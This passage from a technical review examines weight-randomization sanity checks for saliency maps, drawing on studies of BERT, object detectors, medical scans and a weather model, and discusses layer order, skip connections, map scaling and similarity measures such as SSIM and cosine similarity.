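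Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on text, using the language model BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The median cosine similarity between maps from before and after randomization was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. They argued that this is because BERT represents each word by many numbers, each with its own attribution, and positive and negative values can cancel when these are added up to get one score per word. A sentence also has no outline for the multiplier to preserve.

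The comparison is hard to interpret because they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. The two kinds of input behaved much alike on the Spearman rank correlations in their appendix. Once the last layer was randomized, the correlation fell to about zero for images, with or without the multiplier, and its median was near zero for text. The contrast may therefore come mostly from SSIM, which responds to outlines that only the images have.

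Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which is worth doing even with a well-chosen task. Adding a square next to a digit doesn't remove the digit's outline from the multiplier, so the outlines of both objects may remain in the map after randomization. The balance of attribution between them can still change.

### Photographs with several objects

Object detectors are well suited to looking for this kind of change because they work on scenes with several objects and each detection concerns only one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* ran the weight test on Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each.

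For 15 photographs, the study measured SSIM and graded the randomized maps by eye on six criteria, each worth plus or minus one point, with a bonus point for meeting any of them. A map gained a point if it spread over several objects, and lost one if it still highlighted only the detected object or if it looked like the output of an edge detector. EfficientDet-D0 got the maximum of 7 points with all four methods, and SSD512 got 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN got 5 with both versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with both versions of guided backpropagation.

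The study concludes that the detector matters more than the attribution method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would remove negative signals, so the method behaves like the plain gradient and its high score is effectively the plain gradient's. For Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and SSIM stayed high even when the centre of the pattern moved across the image. The study also contradicts itself, since every combination passes the weight test in its discussion but only EfficientDet-D0 passes in its conclusion. With 15 images and no stated threshold, the scores are more useful as descriptions of what changed than as a ranking.

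For the label test, the study trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris. It gave the objects random classes, added noise to the positions of their boxes, and trained the detector until its mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) reached 80% on the training images. All the methods' maps changed, but for some objects only in intensity and texture, so the study suggests running the test separately for each class. The changes can't be attributed to the class labels alone, because the boxes were wrong too.

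### Medical scans and weather forecasts

Chest radiographs are a harder case than photographs because every image has ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places, and the sign of disease may be small. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Inception v3 on each of two sets of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. They then ran the top-down test with eight methods on both sets.

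Unlike Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, they set a threshold for passing. It was the average SSIM over 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, with each pair showing two different radiographs. A method passed if the mean SSIM between its original maps and its maps from the fully randomized network was below this threshold. The idea is that randomizing the weights should change a map at least as much as switching to another image does. The table gives the mean SSIM after full randomization, followed by the threshold.

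| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
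| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

Three methods, including the plain gradient, failed on one set and passed on the other, although the architecture and procedure were the same. This may be partly because the images also affect the threshold. Sets of more similar radiographs tend to produce more similar maps, which raises the threshold and makes the test easier to pass.

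Some results were also very close to the threshold. Guided backpropagation passed on pneumothorax by 0.004, and only after every layer had been randomized. If the SSIM of the 50 pairs varied as much as the listed standard deviation of 0.076, the threshold is uncertain by about 0.01, so a different 50 pairs could have reversed the result.

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of an image, failed on both sets by a wide margin. Yet it was the best of the eight methods at locating the disease. On the pneumonia images, it scored 0.519 for locating the marked area, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Arun and colleagues also scored a single fixed map, the average of all the boxes that experts had drawn on the training and validation images. This map scored 0.465, higher than any of the other seven methods, without using the network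 or the patient's radiograph. Pneumonia evidently appears in predictable enough places that a map can score fairly well by always highlighting the same area.

They also compared maps from two separately trained copies of the network, and the result makes the XRAI failure look worse. On pneumothorax, the XRAI maps differed more between the two trained copies (mean SSIM 0.643) than between the trained network and its fully randomized version (0.814).

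Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, compared trained networks only with each other. They trained the same network ten times, from different random starts, to recognize Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, and added up the attribution in each region of the brain. On average, two of these networks shared 96.8% of their ten highest-scoring regions with LRP, 96.6% with guided backpropagation, 84.6% with occlusion and 72.6% with gradient times input.

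Eitel and Ritter prefer methods with high overlap, because retraining the same model ought to give similar explanations. But a method that did not depend on the network at all would have an overlap of 100%. The scans were all aligned to a standard brain, and summing attribution over each region favours large regions such as the white matter, so anatomy alone could produce much of the agreement. When they ranked the regions by the ratio of attribution in patients to attribution in healthy people, which cancels some of the shared anatomy, the overlap fell to 78.0% for LRP and 68.6% for guided backpropagation. They suggest that it fell for a different reason, because healthy people's maps contain little attribution to divide by. Maps from a few random networks would help show how much of the overlap comes from training.

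A forecast differs from all of these because the input contains no object to find. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) ran the weight test on Aurora, a global weather model. It explained three forecasts: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. It ran each method 15 times, using five random draws of the weights for each forecast.

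After full randomization, the maps from integrated gradients and from two methods that hide parts of the input, RISE and ViT-CX, became nearly constant in all 15 runs. The gradient maps became nearly constant in 10 of the 15. The maps' energy, a measure of how strongly they vary, fell on average to between about 0.006% and 0.07% of the original. Evidently, the randomized model's output hardly depended on its input, so there was almost nothing left to attribute.

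This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it is less informative about their patterns. The paper reports a correlation between old and new maps only for the gradient (0.009). For integrated gradients, the multiplier might still have kept the pattern of the weather fields in a faint map, and rescaling the map to full brightness could have made them visible. Koprolin and colleagues treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and describe the results as preliminary.

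### Building a test set

A good test set for the weight randomization test has at least two clearly visible objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. The others should be equally common in every class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this with six kinds of geometric shape on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images, so a network can't predict the class from the background.

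The position of the deciding object should also vary, or a fixed map could do as well as the average box did on the pneumonia images. The two objects should be similar in size, brightness and sharpness, because otherwise a map may highlight one of them simply because it stands out, as the watermark did. A good control is to train two networks on the same images, one for each object, as Yona and Greenfeld did with digits and shapes. If the square is brighter than the digit, it is brighter for both networks, so its brightness alone can't explain a difference between their maps.

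Before looking at any maps, the analyst should check that each network uses the object meant to determine its prediction. Replacing that object with another should change the prediction, while replacing the irrelevant object should not. A network with an accuracy of 0.77 may fail this check on some images, which are best left out or reported separately.

The analyst can then measure what share of the attribution falls on each object. If the share on the digit is 80% for the network that names digits, 25% for the one that names shapes and 50% for a random network, the maps clearly reflect what each network learned. If all three shares are about 50%, the similarity is much stronger evidence against the method than it would be on plain MNIST, because here the correct maps should differ.

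Images from the intended application are still needed alongside such a set. The gradient followed the deciding object in Yona and Greenfeld's pictures but failed on the pneumothorax radiographs, so a radiology department would also need to run the test on its own scans. It could approximate the two-object design by adding an artificial mark to some scans and training one network to detect the mark and another to detect the disease.

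## Choosing which layers to randomize

An attribution method that only added up the first layer's activations at each pixel couldn't explain why a network chose one class over another, because its map wouldn't depend on any of the later layers. Top-down randomization would reveal this, since the map would stay the same until the last step, when the first layer is randomized. Bottom-up randomization would change the map at the first step, and randomizing the whole network at once would change it too, so an analyst who ran only those two tests would pass the method.

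The choice of layers also affects how much a faithful map should change. If part of the network is still intact, the map may correctly look much as it did before.

### What each order tests

| Order | Network partway through | What a changed map shows | What an unchanged map may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Random upper layers on trained lower ones | The map depends on the upper layers | The method ignores the upper layers, or the lower layers already settle much of the map |
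| Bottom-up | Trained upper layers on random lower ones | The map depends on the lower layers | The method ignores the lower layers |
| Independent | One random layer among trained ones | The map depends on that layer | The method ignores that layer, or the output hardly depends on it |
| Full | Everything random | The map depends on some of the weights | The map comes from the image and the architecture |

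Software may choose which layers to randomize without the analyst noticing. The open-source toolbox Xplique includes a version of the test, *Model Randomization Metric*, that randomizes only the top 25% of layers by default. A high similarity score from a default run therefore does not show whether the map depends on the other 75%.

A method may still depend on the top 25% of layers even if its map partly survives their randomization. Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map should partly survive top-down randomization. To explain why guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient-based methods in this test but better in an occlusion test, they point to skip connections, strongly active units and features that the intact layers ignore.

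### Features that the intact layers ignore

Halfway through a top-down test, the network consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$:

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi_k}\,\frac{\partial\phi_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

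If the lower layers don't respond to pixel $i$, the second factor is zero in every term, so the gradient at that pixel is zero whatever the random weights are. Binder and colleagues point out that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP also assign little or no attribution to a feature the model doesn't respond to. Pixels that the lower layers don't respond to should therefore be dark in both maps.

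When only the upper layers are randomized, pixels that the lower layers ignore can have a large effect on the similarity score. Suppose that the lower layers ignore 80 of an image's 100 pixels, and that randomizing the upper layers puts the scores of the other 20 in a new random order. If the analyst takes absolute values, the 80 ignored pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the Spearman rank correlation between the maps is still about 0.98. If the analyst keeps the signs, and the random network gives the 20 pixels positive and negative scores at random, the correlation is zero on average.

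Binder and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16. They kept the network intact up to layer 12, randomized the rest five times, and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outlines of a fish and the fingers holding it stood out in the maps before and after randomization, as did a golf ball and its hole. A lake and an area of grass stayed dark, and both were already relatively dark in a map that explained the activations at layer 12 directly, without using the upper layers.

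The chain-rule argument is sound, but it strictly covers only pixels to which the lower layers don't respond at all. A trained network probably responds at least a little to most of the pixels in a lake. The VGG-16 experiment also used only LRP, one of the methods whose faithfulness is in dispute. If LRP were insensitive to the upper layers, the same outlines would survive in its maps.

### Skip connections around the random weights

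Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the output of a later layer. If the layers in between have random weights, the copied signal still gets past them.

Binder and colleagues showed this with ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier with many skip connections. They randomized one convolutional layer at a time and compared the network's 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores stayed clearly correlated. For a layer near the output, they then split the LRP map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part that came through the random weights. The part from the random weights changed a lot, but it was weaker than the part from the skip connection, which stayed practically the same, so the whole map barely changed.

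They describe this with an approximation in which the output is a sum of two terms:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x).$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights. If the attribution method is linear, meaning that its map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps, randomization leaves the map of $B$ unchanged within the total map. Suppose that the map of $B$ has four times the variance of the map of $A$ across the pixels. If randomization replaces the map of $A$ with an unrelated one of equal variance, and neither is correlated with the map of $B$, the total maps before and after randomization will have a correlation of $4/(4+1)=0.8$. A much lower correlation would mean that the linear method was misrepresenting the model.

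This is a good reason not to expect a large change when only one layer is random. It is a weaker defence of maps that change little in a top-down test, because that test starts by randomizing the layer that produces the class scores. Skip connections can still bring trained features to that layer, but its random weights will combine them into meaningless class scores. In that case, the approximation has no fixed term $B$.

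### Strongly active units

A randomized upper layer also receives much larger activations from some lower units than from others. Binder and colleagues argue that the strongly active units will probably still contribute most to the output, so a faithful map should still highlight the parts of the image that activate them.

Their Theorem 2 makes this precise for a single unit with random weights. It divides the activations that feed into the unit into a strong group $X_L$ and a weak group $X_S$. All the activations are non-negative, and every strong one is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Write $L=\sum w_lx_l$ for the strong group's total contribution and $S=\sum w_sx_s$ for the weak group's. The theorem states that the probability of $0<L\le S$ is the tail of a Cauchy distribution,

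$$P(Z\ge K)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}},$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of units in the groups. If the groups are equally large, $\gamma=1$. With $K=5$ the tail is then about 6.3%, and with $K=10$ it is 3.2%. If there are nine weak units for every strong one, $\gamma=3$, and the tail at $K=5$ rises to 17%.

The proof gives a slightly different result from the theorem. $L$ and $S$ are independent normal variables with mean zero, so $S/L$ has a Cauchy distribution, and the formula above is an upper bound on the probability that $S/L\ge1$. By symmetry, half of that probability comes from cases where both sums are negative and $S$ is the more negative one. The formula therefore bounds the probability that $S\ge L$ given that $L$ is positive, and the joint event in the theorem is half as likely.

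For a map of absolute values, it matters more whether the weak group's total is at least as large in magnitude as the strong group's. This includes cases where the two totals have opposite signs, so its probability is twice the Cauchy tail. The table gives all three probabilities when every strong activation is exactly $K$ times every weak one.

| $K$ | Weak units per strong unit | $0<L\le S$ | $S\ge L$, given $L>0$ | $\lvert S\rvert\ge\lvert L\rvert$ |
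|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 8.6% | 17.2% | 34.4% |

So the strong group usually outweighs the weak one, but a much larger weak group has a fair chance of outweighing it. Binder and colleagues also consider the average contribution per unit, which corresponds better to how bright a region looks. Averaging inverts $\gamma$, so nine weak units per strong one gives $\gamma=1/3$, and the 17% becomes 2.1%.

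They estimated the theorem's probability from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and found it rather low. In most layers of the first two networks, at least 30% of the activations were zero, and units with zero activation contribute nothing through the weights.

The step from activations to maps is less secure because it requires a method to score one input above another when its contribution $w_ix_i$ is larger, at least when both contributions are positive. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a form of LRP meet this requirement, but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation don't. Suppose two units have activations 10 and 1 and weights 1 and 3. The first contributes 10 to the output and the second only 3, but both methods score the first unit 1 and the second 3. Theorem 2 alone therefore can't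 explain why guided backpropagation maps survive randomization.

### Does bottom-up randomization avoid the problem?

Randomizing from the bottom up destroys the trained features before they reach the upper layers, so neither the ignored pixels nor the strong activations carry over from training. Binder and colleagues suggested bottom-up randomization as a possible improvement but didn't test it.

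Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Both networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.1%, once either the first or the last layer was randomized. Every method's maps changed more in the bottom-up test, and the differences between the methods shrank. Guided backpropagation and a form of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, were clearly sensitive to the weights in the bottom-up test.

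Hedström and colleagues then randomized only the first or only the last layer, and computed LRP maps for the output of an intermediate layer and for the final output. Randomizing the first layer changed both maps. Randomizing the last layer changed only the map for the final output, and changed it less than randomizing the first layer did. They took this as evidence that bottom-up randomization disrupts the model's reasoning more thoroughly. However, randomizing the last layer could not have changed the intermediate layer's map, because that map doesn't depend on the layers above it.

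Bottom-up randomization doesn't replace the top-down test, though. The method that adds up first-layer activations would do very well in the bottom-up test. Guided backpropagation may be doing well for a similar reason, since Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that its maps were invariant to the weights of the higher layers. The bottom-up order can show a lot about whether a map reflects the features a network has learned, but only top-down or independent randomization tests whether the map also depends on the layers that choose between classes.

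### Measuring the output first

The analyst should measure how much the model's output changed before judging how much a map should have changed. In the ResNet-34 experiment, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomized, so a similar map was the right result, although without the scores it could have looked like a failure of the attribution method.

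Accuracy is too crude for this purpose, because it fell to chance in both of Hedström and colleagues' tests even though only one order left the lower layers' features intact. The class scores for a single image can also be misleading. In the small network with two hidden units, replacing the output weights $(1,-1)$ with $(-1,1)$ left the output at 0 for the input $(2,1)$, but reversed the effect of both features. Changing the input to $(0,1)$ turns off the second hidden unit and leaves the first with an activation of 1, so the trained network's output rises from 0 to 1, while the random network's falls from 0 to −1.

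It is therefore better to measure how both networks respond to changes in the input. The analyst can divide the image into 49 patches, hide each one in turn, and record how much the class score changes in the trained network and in the partly random one. The correlation between the two lists of changes is a rough estimate of how similar two faithful maps should be. If it is 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between the maps is no cause for concern. But if the maps have a correlation of 0.9 when the lists have one of only 0.1, the method probably isn't responding to what changed in the model.

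The estimate is rough because it depends on what fills the hidden patches and because some patches may matter only in combination. The maps should also be processed the same way as the lists. If the analyst takes absolute values of the attributions, the comparison should use the absolute values of the changes in the class score.

Binder and colleagues suggest correcting the test itself. One option is to compute a map for the activations of the last intact layer and leave out any input features with a score of zero. In a network with skip connections, the analyst could compare only the part of the map that passes through the random weights. They acknowledge that such corrections have to suit the particular architecture, so the test would lose one of its main advantages, that it works the same way for any network.

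### A layer that seemed not to matter

Such a measurement would make the scores that Meijer and Bos (2025) report for each layer in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* easier to interpret. Their method explains why a network gives two inputs similar or different embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent them. It hides random parts of one image and measures how far each masked copy's embedding is from that of the other input. It then builds the map by contrasting the masks that gave the largest distances with those that gave the smallest.

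Meijer and Bos tested the method on VGG16 with a picture of a bee, explaining its distance from a picture of a fly. The Spearman correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed between −0.27 and 0.28 throughout the top-down test, and between −0.18 and 0.30 in the bottom-up test. The masks were based on an 8×8 grid, so each map contained only about 64 independent values, and correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction could easily be chance. These results support their conclusion that the maps depend on the learned weights.

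In the independent test, by contrast, the map's correlation with the original stayed above 0.5 for eight of the 16 layers when only that layer was randomized, and it was 0.92 for layer 4. Meijer and Bos don't report how much the distances changed, but their method uses the network only to obtain those distances and builds the map from their order. If randomizing layer 4 had thoroughly rearranged the order, the map would almost certainly have changed too. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore more likely to have occurred because the network still behaved much as before than because the method ignored an important layer.

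This is still surprising, because VGG16 has no skip connections and every signal has to pass through that layer. One possible explanation is that the randomization changed the layer very little.

### Shuffling weights instead of redrawing them

Meijer and Bos shuffled each layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so their mean, spread and extreme values stay the same. The advantage is that signals in the network tend to stay about as strong as they were.

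Redrawn weights may be much smaller or larger than the trained ones. In a network of 16 ReLU layers without biases or normalization, halving every weight would shrink the output by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A map could then become almost zero because of the scale of the weights, even if their arrangement made no difference. Binder and colleagues reduced this risk by re-initializing the layers with a scheme for ReLU networks that sets the spread of the weights to keep signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer.

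Shuffling a layer's weights preserves some of what the network learned. If training made most of the weights negative, most will still be negative after shuffling. The argument from a random network requires a network that has learned nothing, and a shuffled network does not quite meet that requirement. Theorem 2 may not apply to a shuffled network either, because the theorem assumes weights with mean zero.

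Shuffling can also change very little by chance. Shuffling the output weights $(1,-1)$ of the small network returns them to their original order half the time. Large layers have far more possible orders, but it's worth checking which values the program moves. If it only rearranged the three rows of a 3×3 filter, one in six arrangements would leave the filter unchanged. A mistake like that could produce a correlation of 0.92 in a network without skip connections, though nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

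Redrawing the weights from their initialization distribution is the better default because it produces a network that has learned nothing. Shuffling the trained weights is a useful second test because it preserves their scale. If the map changes just as much after shuffling, a change in scale can't be the main reason.

### Using only the fully random network

Hedström and colleagues propose comparing the trained network only with a fully random one, to avoid the problems of partly random networks. This requires two maps per image instead of one for every randomization step, and no trained layer remains to preserve part of the original map.

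If the analyst tests only a fully random network, they can't tell which layers the map depends on. For example, the SmoothGrad maps of apple plants depended very little on the layers closest to the diagnosis, and this test would probably have missed that. It would also pass a method that used only the first layer.

Full randomization doesn't remove the influence of the image, because the image is the input to the first random layer, just as the activations of the lower layers are in a top-down test. Gradient times input will therefore still outline an MNIST digit, which is correct if the baseline is a black image.

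The fully random network is still a good place to start, because a map that doesn't change even then is hard to defend as evidence about the weights. If the map does change, the analyst can randomize only the output layer, then the upper half of the network, and measure the change in the output each time. This takes two more maps per image and would expose a method that depends only on the lower layers.

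## Preparing and comparing the two maps

Suppose that a map of four pixels has the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) with the trained network and (4, 3, −2, −1) with a random one. If the analyst takes absolute values, the two maps are identical and their Spearman rank correlation is 1. If the analyst keeps the signs, the scores rank from lowest to highest as (4, 1, 3, 2) in the first map and (4, 3, 1, 2) in the second. For $n$ pixels without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

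$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times8}{4\times15}=0.2.$$

The weight randomization test would therefore seem to show either no change or a large one, depending on how the analyst prepared the maps. The scaling of the maps and the choice of similarity score can affect the result just as much.

### Keeping or removing the signs

*A Note about*, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly's reply to the workshop version of the 2018 tests, deals mainly with the signs of attributions. The workshop paper had compared absolute values and found that integrated gradients maps of MNIST digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the original maps as successive layers were randomized. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the average correlation over 50 digits fell to 0.0.

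They traced the high correlation to the absolute values and the black background together. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network computes, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Once the analyst takes absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, as the ignored pixels did in the top-down example. If a share $p$ of the pixels has a score of zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

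$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

If two maps of absolute scores have the same zero pixels but are otherwise unrelated, their Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. If the analyst keeps the signs, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, between the positive and negative scores, and no longer raise the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly also tried keeping the absolute values but leaving out the black pixels.

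| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, without black pixels | about 0.4 |
| With signs, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the multiplier $x-\bar x$, which makes bright pixels more likely to get large scores under any weights. To confirm this, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied each image by two unrelated random vectors and compared the absolute values of the results. The average correlation was 0.424, so after randomization the maps were only about as similar as the image alone would make them. This is good evidence that integrated gradients depends on the weights, at least for MNIST, but they noted that it doesn't show the explanations are trustworthy.

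Keeping the signs doesn't help a viewer who goes by the outline, which remained visible in Adebayo and colleagues' maps of the junco. Sundararajan and Taly suggested improving the picture by showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their examples, parts of a digit 8 changed from positive to negative as the network became random, and scores that had covered whole strokes became disjointed. But they showed only a few digits. They also agreed that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference.

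The comparison should therefore use the map in the form people will see. If a hospital's software shows radiologists a heat map of absolute values, a signed correlation of zero doesn't show that the heat maps differ, because the radiologists never see the signs. If the software shows evidence for and against a disease in two colours, the signed correlation is more relevant. Reporting both the signed and absolute-value correlations takes almost no extra work, since both are computed from the same maps.

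Signs also mean different things in different methods. A negative score from integrated gradients means that the pixel counted against the class. A negative gradient means only that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, and the pixel can be just as important as one with a positive gradient. In their 2024 experiments, Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for SmoothGrad and for the gradient map that shows only magnitude. They kept only the positive values for Grad-CAM, as its definition requires, and kept the signs for the other methods.

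Combining the colour channels may already have removed the signs. A colour photograph has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so the gradient also has three values there, which the analyst has to combine into one. Averaging them keeps the sign but lets opposite values cancel, so 3, −3 and 0 become 0. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares avoids this and gives 4.2, but the result can never be negative, so a signed comparison of such maps is the same as an absolute one.

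Some researchers choose between signed and absolute values by tuning. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) introduces saliency methods that split a ReLU network into two parts with non-negative weights. For these and several established methods, Zimmermann and Loho tried different layers with and without absolute values on 50 validation images. They selected the settings that did best at locating the object and at finding pixels whose removal lowered the class score. For LRP, they chose signed values on VGG16 and absolute values on ResNet18. Such tuning may be a reasonable way to get a better map, but a randomization test should then use the same setting as the final map. For all but one of their metrics, Zimmermann and Loho also had to stop the evaluation library Quantus from taking absolute values by default.

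Averaging signed correlations across random draws can be misleading. In the small network with two hidden units, one random draw of the output weights exactly reversed the sign of the gradient. If half the draws left a map unchanged and the other half reversed its sign, the correlations would be 1 and −1, and their average would be 0. That average would make the maps look unrelated, although every draw produced the same map apart from the sign. Plotting the correlation for each draw would reveal this.

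### Scaling the two maps

Multiplying a map by a positive number does not change its rank correlation, Pearson correlation or cosine similarity with another map. It does change their SSIM and mean squared difference, so the analyst has to put the maps on a common scale before using either measure.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1. Alexander Binder and colleagues object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this makes every score depend on the single most extreme one. The largest of many random draws is an unstable number. With a normal distribution, for example, it keeps growing as the number of draws increases, whereas the average of the squares settles down. They suggest dividing by the square root of the average square instead:

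$$\tilde E_i=\frac{E_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d E_j^2}}.$$

Suppose a map has 100 pixels, 99 with scores of 1 or −1 and one with a score of 10. After randomization, the extreme score is 20 and the others are the same size as before. If we divide each map by its largest score, the 99 ordinary scores fall in size from 0.1 to 0.05, or by 50%. With Binder and colleagues' scaling, they fall from 0.71 to 0.45, or by 37%. So their method reduces the influence of an extreme score but doesn't remove it.

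Binder and colleagues prefer to measure how far the scores are from zero, rather than from the map's average as the standard deviation does, because a score of zero means no contribution. For the same reason, it's better not to rescale a signed map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. That would turn (−1, 0, 3) into (0, 0.25, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) into (0, 0.75, 1), so the middle pixel would appear to have changed a lot although it contributed nothing in either map.

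Scaling to a fixed range is still useful for display, because the colours need one. Binder and colleagues' scaling doesn't produce a fixed range, so an analyst may need one version of the map for display and another for comparison.

Either kind of scaling hides a change in the overall size of the scores, as it would have for the weather model whose maps nearly vanished after randomization, so the average square before scaling is also worth reporting. If a map is zero everywhere, the analyst can't scale it, and its correlation with any other map is undefined. This happened in one draw out of four for guided backpropagation in the small network. Many programs return a missing value here, and leaving these values out of the average would discard the draws in which the map changed the most.

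### What the similarity scores compare

SSIM compares two maps one patch at a time and averages the results. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2c_{AB}}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

The first factor compares the patches' means, $m_A$ and $m_B$. The second is high when the patches have a large covariance $c_{AB}$ relative to their variances, $v_A$ and $v_B$. The constants keep the denominators away from zero. The usual values are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible scores. For maps with scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is 0.0009.

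If both patches have the same mean and a variance of 0.04, a covariance of 0.02 gives an SSIM of 0.51, and a covariance of zero gives 0.011. In much flatter patches, the constants in the SSIM formula largely determine the score. If both variances are 0.0001, a covariance of zero gives 0.82, and patches that are blank in both maps get 1. Two maps with blank backgrounds covering 80% of the image will therefore have an SSIM of about 0.8 even if the rest is unrelated. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed so high in 2018, because its maps are often blank over large areas.

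The scaling of the maps can have the same effect. If each map has one pixel twenty times as extreme as any other, dividing by the largest score reduces the variance of the other pixels from 0.04 to 0.0001 and raises the SSIM of unrelated patches from 0.011 to 0.82. Binder and colleagues' scaling, which sets the variance of a zero-mean map to 1, avoids some of this but does not fix the range $L$. If the program sets $L$ to 1, unrelated patches get an SSIM of 0.0004, but if it uses the observed range, say 20, they get 0.15. An SSIM score is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the scaling, the range and the patch size.

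HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) correlation compares the edges in two maps. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradients. The program divides each map into cells (16×16 pixels in 2018), records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. The usual version treats opposite directions as the same, so a bright region can turn dark without lowering the score if its outline stays in place. This is how the KernelSHAP maps in *Playing the network backward* could score highly even though the order of their pixels had largely changed.

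Pearson correlation is sensitive to a few very large scores. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 20) have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 because they share one extreme pixel, but their rank correlation is −0.14 because the other five pixels are in reverse order. A similar effect may explain why *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found its maps more alike by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

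Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so maps of positive scores can look alike merely because all their scores are positive. If two unrelated maps have the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

When the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, this is 0.96.

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports an example of this from a small vision transformer for medical images. The model divides an image into 196 patches and produces its own map, in which every patch has a positive score and the scores add up to 1. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps for four images from each of seven medical data sets. The average cosine similarity was 0.963, which would normally suggest that the map had hardly changed, but the rank correlation was negative. The top tenth of patches in the old and new maps had an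 overlap of only 0.109, or about two of the top twenty patches, compared with 0.10 expected by chance.

Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. It can also mislead when comparing methods. After randomization, integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity of the methods tested, 0.628, while RISE and a method based on the transformer's attention had values close to 1. This difference may come from how even the maps are rather than how much they depend on the weights, because the rank correlation and the overlap of the brightest patches also fell for RISE and the attention method.

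| Score | What it compares | What can keep it high after randomization |
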